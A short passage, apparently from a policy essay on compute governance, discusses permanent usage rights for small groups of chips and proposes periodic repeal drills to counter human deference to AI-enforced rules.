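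A few permanent rights could limit this kind of expansion. Aarne and Petrie propose that small groups of chips should always be free to run any computation, and compare this guarantee to a bill of rights. They also consider a rule that would let restrictions loosen over time but never tighten. Both would protect users from later abuse, but both could become dangerous if better algorithms allowed a small group of chips to do serious harm, because governments would be unable to tighten the restrictions in response.

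Even a well-protected procedure can become a formality. *Here Are The Pathways* cites evidence that people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to them, so people voting on AI-enforced rules might simply approve whatever the AI systems advise. To guard against this, governments could practise repeal every few years by suspending a minor rule for a month, checking that the inspectors, chips and AI systems all follow the order, and then restoring the rule.
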